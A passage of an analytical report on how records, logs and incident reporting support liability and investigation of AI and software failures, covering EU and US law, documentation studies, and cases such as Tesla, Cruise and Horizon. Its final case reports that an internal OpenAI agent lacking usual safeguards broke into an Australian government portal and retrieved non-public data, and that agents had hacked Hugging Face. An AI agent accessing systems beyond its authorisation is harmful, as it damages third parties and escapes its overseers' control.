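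The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, though that is hard without records. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes the presumption for non-disclosure as a powerful incentive to cooperate. The directive's recitals mention products that lack the legally required means of logging.

Routine deletion is the weak point. The manufacturer would argue that a log deleted in October 2030 was no longer at its disposal in May 2031, so it did not fail to disclose anything. The directive's wording favours this argument. The patient could reply that seven months was too short for a system whose mistakes can cause lasting injury, and that the manufacturer therefore breached the AI Act. A court would then have to decide whether the duty to keep logs is a safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. This is less obvious than it is for the duty to build logging into the product.

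The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely and proving them is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity. Losing the log makes proof harder, but it also removes evidence the patient might have used to show likelihood. The surviving test report could fill that gap, since the AI Act requires the manufacturer to keep it for ten years.

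How the patient can get the log for a court case depends on who holds it. The directive's disclosure rule applies to the defendant, and a hospital that only uses the software is not normally liable under the directive, so the patient would have to rely on national procedure or data protection law to get the hospital's log. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer. If the software used another company's model, the patient could sue that company too and seek its records.

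The time limits for suing are far longer than the minimum period for keeping logs. The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product entered the market or was substantially modified. For injuries that are slow to appear, it can last 25 years, and the manufacturer may have discarded the technical documentation as well as the logs long before then.

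### Claims outside the directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people like the CV applicant bring fault-based claims, including some for discrimination. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose and preserve evidence. If a provider or deployer failed to comply, the court could have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

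The applicant therefore has to rely on discrimination law and national court procedure. Under EU equality law, the employer must disprove discrimination once the applicant establishes facts that suggest it. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected candidate has no right under those rules to see the employer's information about the appointment. But a national court may count an employer's complete refusal to provide information among the facts suggesting discrimination. This gives the employer some reason to answer, though the consequence of refusing is less certain than the product directive's presumption.

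US courts give claimants wider access to records. In federal civil cases, the applicant could demand relevant records from the employer before trial and subpoena them from a provider that was not being sued. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. Missing crash data became an issue in litigation over Tesla's driver-assistance software.

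Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it from any source. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm, such as allowing evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable to that party, telling the jury to presume so, or deciding the whole case against that party.

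In a US version of the CV case, an employer that carelessly let its system delete the ranking in month 15, a month after the complaint, could face the milder measures. If it deleted the ranking to defeat the claim, it could lose the case. Rule 37(e) would impose no measures if the employer deleted the ranking in month 13, before it had reason to expect a dispute, but other laws, such as California's four-year rule, could still make that deletion unlawful.

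### Do these rules reward good records or few records?

Manufacturers of software that can injure people are, on balance, better off keeping good records. The Product Liability Directive penalises a manufacturer that withholds evidence or leaves out required logging. It also requires the manufacturer to prove most defences. For example, a manufacturer may avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Dated test reports and risk assessments are the natural evidence for this. A manufacturer also needs records showing which component failed if it has paid compensation and wants to recover the money from the component's supplier.

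Providers of CV-screening systems have an incentive to keep little beyond what the law requires. ALARM-7, the unanswered warning from month 10, would be some of the applicant's best evidence. A provider that had never monitored the ratio would have no such alarm to disclose. It might have breached its monitoring duties, but a vague monitoring plan could make that hard to prove, and neither Article 86 nor the Product Liability Directive would give the applicant a presumption to make up for the missing evidence.

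A provider also chooses its retention period before it knows which log entries will help it. If it believes its system is sound, it should expect long-term logs to help its defence more often than they hurt it. A provider that suspects faults should expect the opposite, so it has the strongest reason to keep logs for only six months, although its records are the ones an investigator would most want.

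Lawmakers could reduce this advantage without requiring companies to keep every CV for ten years. They could require companies to keep individual logs for at least as long as people have to bring a claim, and let courts presume a fault if a company deletes them earlier. They could also give national authorities the same power to order retention that the AI Office has.

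## Do organisations keep such records in practice?

Providers of CV-screening software have some reason to keep few records, but incentives alone don't determine what companies do. The best test would be to take real complaints at a sample of companies and try to trace each one to a software version, an approval and a design assumption. Researchers rarely get the access this requires, so they mostly count the documentation that developers publish, the audits that employers post, and the incident reports that manufacturers send to regulators.

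In all these counts, a researcher who finds no record usually can't tell whether the company never made one, made one but kept it private, or published it somewhere the researcher didn't look. The counts also don't measure compliance with the EU AI Act, whose record-keeping duties don't yet apply to CV screening.

### What developers write about their models

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count, though its data are now four years old. It examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as they stood in October 2022. About 43 per cent had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads, so widely used models usually had some documentation. Software searched each card for keywords that mark the standard sections.

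| Section | Present in all 32,111 cards | Present in the cards of the top 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

An investigator would most want the evaluation and limitations sections. Only about a quarter of the cards with an evaluation section reported results in it, or roughly 4 per cent of all cards. The results were typically a single figure for the whole test set, with no breakdown by group.

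The environmental sections suggest that a section is more likely to be filled in when software writes it. Model-building tools automatically wrote 542 of the 639 environmental sections that existed. Developers also filled in the training section more often over time, while most of the sections that need a person's judgement became rarer.

These rates are a poor guide to record-keeping at companies that sell high-risk systems, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and many of those models will never be used for high-risk tasks such as screening job applicants. A keyword search also can't show whether the text is accurate.

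Research inside organisations helps to explain the empty sections. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies. Practitioners who are short of time sometimes copy text from another system's documentation, leave questions unanswered, or reconstruct details later from memory. The people who write the documentation are often not the ones who use it, and the work tends to count for little in their evaluations and promotions.

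Practitioners want to automate as much of the record-keeping as possible. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the parts people would still have to write by hand, such as the reasons for design decisions, may be the most likely to go out of date, even though they matter most for managing risk.

Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations typically prioritise documentation when a regulation requires it or a client asks for it, which offers lawmakers some encouragement. But they chose publications by relevance, without fixed selection rules, and only seven of those they list studied practitioners in their ordinary workplaces. Their review is therefore good evidence of how documentation goes wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. They also found little evidence linking documentation directly to better governance.

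Medical devices are closer to the systems that the AI Act regulates. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 FDA-authorised devices. Manufacturers reported no safety assessment for 71.8 per cent of them and no bias assessment for 91.3 per cent. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and could not determine whether the manufacturer had done a clinical performance study for 180 of them.

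These figures come from public material, mainly the summaries that the FDA publishes on its website, and the FDA receives much fuller files. There has also been some improvement. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read 1,227 such summaries from 1995 to 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20 per cent to over 50 per cent, but the share that described a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before collecting new data, stayed at about 10 per cent.

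### What the large AI companies disclose

The CV provider depends on another company for its language model, and several groups track what such companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third in a yearly series, scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

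The fall is hard to interpret. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made some of the old ones stricter. The group of companies also changed, and only seven of the 13 prepared their own reports, whereas all 14 had done so the year before. Some companies stopped publishing information they had published earlier, so part of the decline is real, but the averages don't show how much of it.

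All 13 companies publish a change log, but six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclose no protocol for versioning and retiring models. A customer of one of these six could learn from the log that the model changed in month 9 but still struggle to establish which version answered a particular call. Companies also disclose less about what happens after release. On average, they earned 69 per cent of the points for information about the release itself, 43 per cent for monitoring after release, 29 per cent for the model's impact and 25 per cent for data on its use.

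Some of the missing usage data are not in the developer's own files. IBM and Writer, two of the highest scorers, sell mainly to other businesses, and both state that they lack information from those customers about how much they use the models and for what. The customers may have this information in their own logs.

Other information existed before outsiders could see it. When companies were first asked to submit reports to the index, in 2024, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Public information can also be hard to find. In 2025, Wan and colleagues used an AI search agent alongside their own researchers for the six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. A blank in such a study can therefore mean that researchers did not ask for the information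 or did not find it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 45 fields for each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. It uses "None found" where the researchers could find no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature did not exist. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 had no public information. The share was highest for business workflow agents, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat products.

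For anyone trying to reconstruct what an agent did, the results are mixed:

- Ten of the 30 show the user a detailed trace of the agent's actions and its reasoning.
- Six show a summary of the reasoning without the details of each tool call.
- Twelve offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.

For many of the business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public sources whether a customer can monitor individual runs. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Fewer than a quarter responded, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments, so most of the blanks remain unexplained.

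A trace shown on a user's screen is also not necessarily stored, so someone who can watch every step today may have nothing to consult in five months. The index covers only general-purpose products, so an agent built solely to screen job applicants would fall outside it.

### Local Law 144 and the missing notice

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Employers that break the law face civil penalties.

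In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and transparency notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

The law leaves each employer to decide whether its tool is covered, so the figures don't show that about 95 per cent of the employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a score or ranking counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the employer in the CV case publishes nothing, it might not use such a tool. It might use one and believe, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters weigh the ranking equally with other factors. Or it might know that the law applies and ignore it. Someone checking the website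 can't tell which of these is true, so finding nothing there is not evidence of a breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Even when an employer is clearly covered, the lack of a notice on its website does not prove that it gave none, because it is allowed to send the notice to candidates by post or email. The audit summary must be on the website, but a student could still miss it.

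The same discretion affects the audits that employers do publish. Nearly all of the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which a difference between groups is usually thought to deserve attention. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. It isn't possible to tell from the published audits which explanation is right.

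A short internal record would remove much of the ambiguity. If employers had to write down which tools they used, how much weight recruiters gave the output and why the law did or did not apply, an inspector could check their reasoning. Local Law 144 doesn't require this of employers that consider themselves exempt, so they may leave no record of that decision, even though it determines whether any other records exist.

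The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had the same difficulty. New York State's Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, states that the agency had trouble identifying breaches, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

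RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the agency had found one. The gap is good evidence that the agency's checks were weak, but less reliable evidence of how many employers broke the law, because "possible" reflects the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues describe. The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, and the results could look different in a year or two.

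A published audit would still be of limited help to someone investigating the CV complaint. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can leave certain periods out of the historical data as long as it discloses the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing firm, collected audits under the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list the reliability of the data among the problems they met.

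The compulsory tests compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so nobody has to test for career breaks. The employer publishes the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool, but need not give a version number. An audit from month 6 would describe version 1, and it could stay on the website until month 18 despite the update in month 9.

Public bodies have a similar problem with their own systems. A later state audit of how New York City governs its AI criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report the tools they use (reported in City & State, 2026). The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. A longer list is progress, but a self-reported list doesn't show which tools the agencies left out.

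### What incident reports leave out

Incident records are easiest to study in US medicine, because the FDA puts the reports it receives about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an early study of 266 safety events involving AI, taken from six years of reports. In 82 per cent of the events, the problem was in acquiring the data that the AI needed, and in 11 per cent it was in the device, including its algorithm. Sixteen per cent involved harm to a patient. An investigator would need a log of the AI's inputs to tell whether an event was caused by a bad scan or a faulty algorithm.

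In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) measured how complete the reports are. They matched 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices and counted the blank fields, treating those marked "No information" as blank.

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
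| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing dates harm traceability most. If a manufacturer updates its software every few months and a report gives neither a date nor a version, readers cannot tell which version was running. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports, so the percentages largely reflect two companies' reporting practices. Babic and colleagues point out that a company with many reports may simply be more diligent about filing them.

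The narratives show that some of the missing information was never collected. In one report, the maker of the glucose monitor says the user refused to troubleshoot with its staff. In another, the user never answered its follow-up messages. Improving the database would not recover those details, but a log on the device might have recorded them.

Even completed fields can mislead. In both of the database's reports of deaths, the manufacturer recorded that the death was unrelated to the device. Another report classed a missed heart problem as an injury, although the manufacturer later traced the error to one of its own analysts, not the software.

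Li and colleagues looked for such mismatches on a larger scale. They gave a language model the text of 1,841 reports, up to July 2025, and had it choose the codes again without seeing the manufacturer's choices. The model differed from the manufacturer on the type of event (death, injury or malfunction) in only 119 cases, but differed far more often on the code for what had gone wrong with the device. Four human reviewers examined about 90 of the disputed reports and, where they had a preference, favoured the model's problem code 74 per cent of the time.

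The human sample is small, and the reviewers often disagreed with each other, but the mistakes are the kind that would mislead an investigator. Many reports about one ultrasound system had the code for a poor-quality image, while the text described a broken probe. A search by code for faults in image-processing software would therefore have returned many hardware failures. Re-reading reports with a language model can correct a code that contradicts the text, but it can't supply a date or version that nobody recorded.

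Some harms are never reported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons, including that staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found reports for only 36 of its 691 devices. The other 655 may have worked well, hospitals may have hardly used them, or their failures may have gone unreported. Without figures on how often each device is used, readers of the database can't tell which explanation applies, so a lack of reports is as ambiguous as the missing notice in New York.

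Babic and colleagues identify a problem that completing the forms better would not solve. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. Its estimates are badly wrong, yet no single result is clearly a malfunction, because an 80 per cent chance allows for some healthy patients. As in the CV case, the fault appears only in the totals, but the reporting system collects individual cases.

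Of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. The researchers searched MAUDE and the safety notices of regulators in 18 European countries for earlier signs of problems with these 43. They found no matching report in either source for 22 of them.

Some of the 22 devices may have had no event to report, because a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests and recall the product before it harms anyone, as should happen in a good system. Ren and colleagues also matched the records by manufacturer and device name, so they could have missed a report filed under a slightly different product name. Either way, in about half the cases, an outsider who starts from the recall cannot trace it back to an event. Among the devices that did have reports, 18 had the problem code "insufficient information", and manufacturers had recalled nine of those.

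### Which link is weakest?

The link from operation to outcome looks weaker than the link from design to operation, mainly because the evidence against it is more direct. Gaps in incident reports are gaps in the record that the regulator received, and in some reports the manufacturer admits that it could not fill them, whereas a gap on a company's website shows only that the public can't see the information.

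By contrast, most of the evidence on the link from design to operation concerns what outsiders can see. A company that publishes no versioning protocol almost certainly still numbers its versions, because its engineers would struggle to manage releases otherwise. The link therefore probably works better inside companies than it appears to from outside. It is weakest between companies, where IBM and Writer don't know how customers use their models, and customers can't see how a supplier has changed a model.

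| Finding | What is probably absent | What may exist out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of model cards had no evaluation section in 2022 | Tests of many small or experimental models | Test reports that companies kept to themselves |
| IBM and Writer lack data on customers' use | The developer's own record | The customers' logs |
| 373 of 391 employers had no audit that students could find | Audits by employers that considered themselves exempt, and often any record of that decision | Audits on pages the students missed, or private legal advice |
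| 32% of incident reports on AI devices had no date | Dates that the manufacturer never obtained | The hospital's or patient's own notes |
| 22 of 43 recalled devices had no matching report | Reports that nobody filed, or events that never happened | Reports under another product name, and the manufacturer's internal tests |

This ranking compares different industries. The incident data come from medical devices, where reporting has been compulsory for decades and a death or injury is usually hard to overlook. In hiring, rejected applicants often don't know that software ranked them, and there is no public equivalent of MAUDE in which to count blank fields. The link from operation to outcome is therefore probably even weaker in hiring, but nobody has the data to measure it.

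## What did records contribute when things went wrong?

Court cases and public inquiries are more useful for judging whether a complete record would have changed anything than counts of blank fields and missing notices, which can't show this. Judges and investigators can make organisations disclose their files. For each of the five cases below, the questions are what was recorded, who held the record, whether it was linked to the claims behind the design, when it reached the people who needed it, and what happened next.

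Three of the cases involve AI: a fatal Tesla crash, a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, and an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website. The other two concern the UK Post Office's accounting software and a Royal Air Force aircraft. Neither involves AI, but official inquiries examined the records in both cases in unusual depth.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the file on the server

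On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. This driver-assistance system steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible. McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

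The car recorded the crash in detail. Within about three minutes, it had packed video, sensor readings and other data into one file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Electrek (2025), a news site on electric vehicles, drew this chronology from the trial transcript. The deletion left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily read, though it is not suspicious in itself, since devices often clear a file after uploading it.

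The police repeatedly tried to get the data but failed. The plaintiffs then hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, to recover it from the car's Autopilot computer. They also enlisted a self-described hacker, who found it in the contents of a chip from the car, The Spokesman-Review reports. Tesla later said in court that it had held the data on its servers all along.

Electrek describes Tesla's conduct as years of deception. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports Tesla's explanation that it made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. The crash file can't settle this, because the accounts differ over what Tesla's staff knew. A record of who searched the servers, when, and what they found would be much better evidence.

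The data was relevant to whether the car's design was defective. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of defect: Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and it did too little to keep drivers attentive. Moore testified that the car's map data marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted, and that the car gave no warning to take over before the impact. If so, the same computer held both a design limit and a record that the car had exceeded it. Vehicle data also supported Tesla's argument that McGee's foot was on the accelerator and had overridden the speed control.

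In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the award at $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School mentions the suggestions of deleted data when discussing the punitive award. But juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much of the $200 million was for the handling of the data rather than the design. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, failing to disclose the file could by itself have led a court to presume a defect.

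Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, for judgment in its favour, a new trial or an amended judgment. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting it on 9 July. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

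### Cruise: a complete video and an incomplete account

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of the whole event and detailed data from the vehicle. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video and relied on it to show what had happened. Connection problems may have cut it short, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

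California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw the footage only up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October, eleven days after the crash. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for that investigation, which is a reason for some caution. The omissions in the written reports are harder to excuse than those in the meetings, though, because a bad connection can't explain them.

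Inside Cruise, tracing the harm through the logs to a design assumption took only weeks. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision. Cruise had programmed the vehicle to pull over after a side collision instead of staying put. The company recalled the collision software in all 950 of its vehicles that November.

The later penalties concerned the reporting:

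| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with closer supervision of Cruise's reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report |

Together these come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had spent billions. Losing the permits cost it far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

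### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA could penalise Cruise under the Standing General Order it issued in June 2021. The order required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, such as Cruise's, and the more common driver-assistance systems, such as Autopilot. It covered a crash if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies could not leave out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

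Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them and update the report on the tenth day. Neither of Cruise's reports mentioned that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

NHTSA's crash reporting form was better suited to tracing a harm than the EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents, which don't list what a report must contain. The form had fields for the version of the automated system and whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, so a reader could trace a crash to a version and a design limit. But companies could ask NHTSA to keep both answers confidential, and many did, so outside researchers often can't trace crashes this way.

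NHTSA amended the order in June 2025. Companies now had five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and they no longer had to file the ten-day update. They also no longer had to report crashes involving driver assistance if the only trigger was that the vehicle was towed away. For automated driving systems, NHTSA set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes.

The longer deadline seems a reasonable trade-off. A report after five days is likely to be more accurate than one after 24 hours, and the extra four days would have made no difference at Cruise, where staff knew the important fact by the next morning. Dropping the update removes a chance for a company to correct itself, although Cruise didn't use it. The tow-away change is a greater loss, because minor crashes can reveal a pattern before somebody dies.

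Companies can report only the crashes they know about. A manufacturer whose cars send back data automatically learns of many more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it files more reports and can look more dangerous. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection.

### Horizon: the error log and the prosecutions

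Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, contains no AI. The Post Office introduced it from 1999, and Fujitsu ran it. Sub-postmasters, who run branches as independent contractors, had to cover the shortfalls that Horizon showed in their accounts. If they did not, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases involving Horizon evidence.

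Fujitsu held two sets of records that could have helped the defendants. One was an archive of each branch's transactions, which could show how a shortfall had arisen. The other was the Known Error Log, in which support staff described software faults and how to deal with them. Related support tickets often identified the branch that had reported a problem. Horizon therefore had most of the parts needed for a record linking software faults to branch transactions.

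The people who needed those parts of the records couldn't get access to them. Sub-postmasters saw only their own branch's reports. The Post Office could request extracts from the transaction archive, but its contract with Fujitsu covered a limited number each year, and in many prosecutions it never obtained them.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, went on trial for theft in October 2010. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for information about faults in Horizon. Shortly before the trial, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug that had produced wrong balances at dozens of branches. One risk listed in their notes was that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. The Post Office did not disclose the notes to the defence, and Misra went to prison.

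The error log came out only when Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants sued the Post Office, whose lawyers had dismissed it as a red herring. In the High Court's 2019 judgment, Mr Justice Fraser relied heavily on the log, found that bugs could and did cause shortfalls, and concluded that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made a fair trial impossible. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

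A better-linked log would not have prevented Misra's conviction. The Post Office claimed in court that Horizon was reliable while its contractor kept a growing list of the system's faults. Comparing the claim with the list required only a willingness to look. Prosecutors already had a duty to show the result to the defence, but they did not carry it out.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made the comparison easier to avoid. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The party relying on the computer therefore doesn't have to prove that it was reliable until the other party produces something that casts doubt on it.

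Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the prosecution in criminal cases to show that a computer had been operating properly before using its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly then applied to computers.

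A sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults to raise a real doubt about Horizon. That evidence was in the error log, which they could get only by persuading a court that there was already a real doubt. A defendant who could say only "I didn't take the money, so the computer must be wrong" had no way to obtain it.

Computers produce a great deal of routine evidence, and the presumption spares prosecutors from having to prove the soundness of every phone, till and breath-testing device. Without it, trials would fill up with technical witnesses whose evidence nobody disputes. But the presumption goes wrong more easily for software than for the clocks and speedometers behind the original rule. People usually notice when a clock is broken, whereas Horizon could produce correct accounts at thousands of branches and a false shortfall at one.

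In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. The ministry suggested separating complex systems such as Horizon from everyday evidence such as text messages and breath-test readings, which would be treated as they are now. Separating the two will be difficult, because a text message that looks simple may still pass through a lot of software.

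The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had earlier proposed another solution, with two stages, in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*. The party relying on the computer first discloses its known faults, its record of changes and any audits of it. If those records raise a doubt, that party then has to prove that the faults did not affect the evidence. This seems the better approach because it doesn't depend on classifying the system in advance. It also gives an advantage in court to an organisation that keeps a good change record, since it can complete the first stage cheaply, while an organisation with no such record would have to explain why it has none.

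### OpenAI and the Medicare portal: 83 days

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance system, publishes spending figures on this website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials.

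Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
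| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know | 92 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had the data but did not know what it contained. It found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the review followed an earlier discovery that OpenAI's agents had hacked into the technology company Hugging Face. The logs were therefore good enough to reveal a two-month-old breach, but OpenAI searched them only after another incident gave it a reason to.

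The next 29 days are harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew. When it did write, it emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message sat for about 36 hours. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledged in September that the company should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

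The government was responsible for the last nine days. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate in timing and method. But it also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

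The timeline begins with the breach. To trace the incident to a design assumption, an investigator would have to go further back, to the decision that an agent without the usual safeguards could safely work on a task that brought it into contact with live government websites. The investigator would want the approval, the tests behind it and the approver's name, but would have to look for them outside the tabled correspondence, which is about the response.

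The government responded quickly once the breach was public. In late September it ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. The regulator could penalise companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents to the government quickly. Legislation may follow in 2027.

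The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support this. In another, the review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

A reporting deadline alone would address only part of the delay. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a 15-day limit that starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. It would not have covered this internal agent, which was not a high-risk system on the market. If it had, OpenAI would have been about two weeks late, and the 54 days before anybody noticed would not have counted. A deadline that starts with awareness also gives a company some reason not to look for incidents.

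The proposed offence could correct this if courts treat monitoring as one of the reasonable steps. OpenAI has promised more monitoring during training and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. That review may find more incidents, which would be evidence of both better reading of the records and worse behaviour by the agents.

### Nimrod: a safety case that missed the fire

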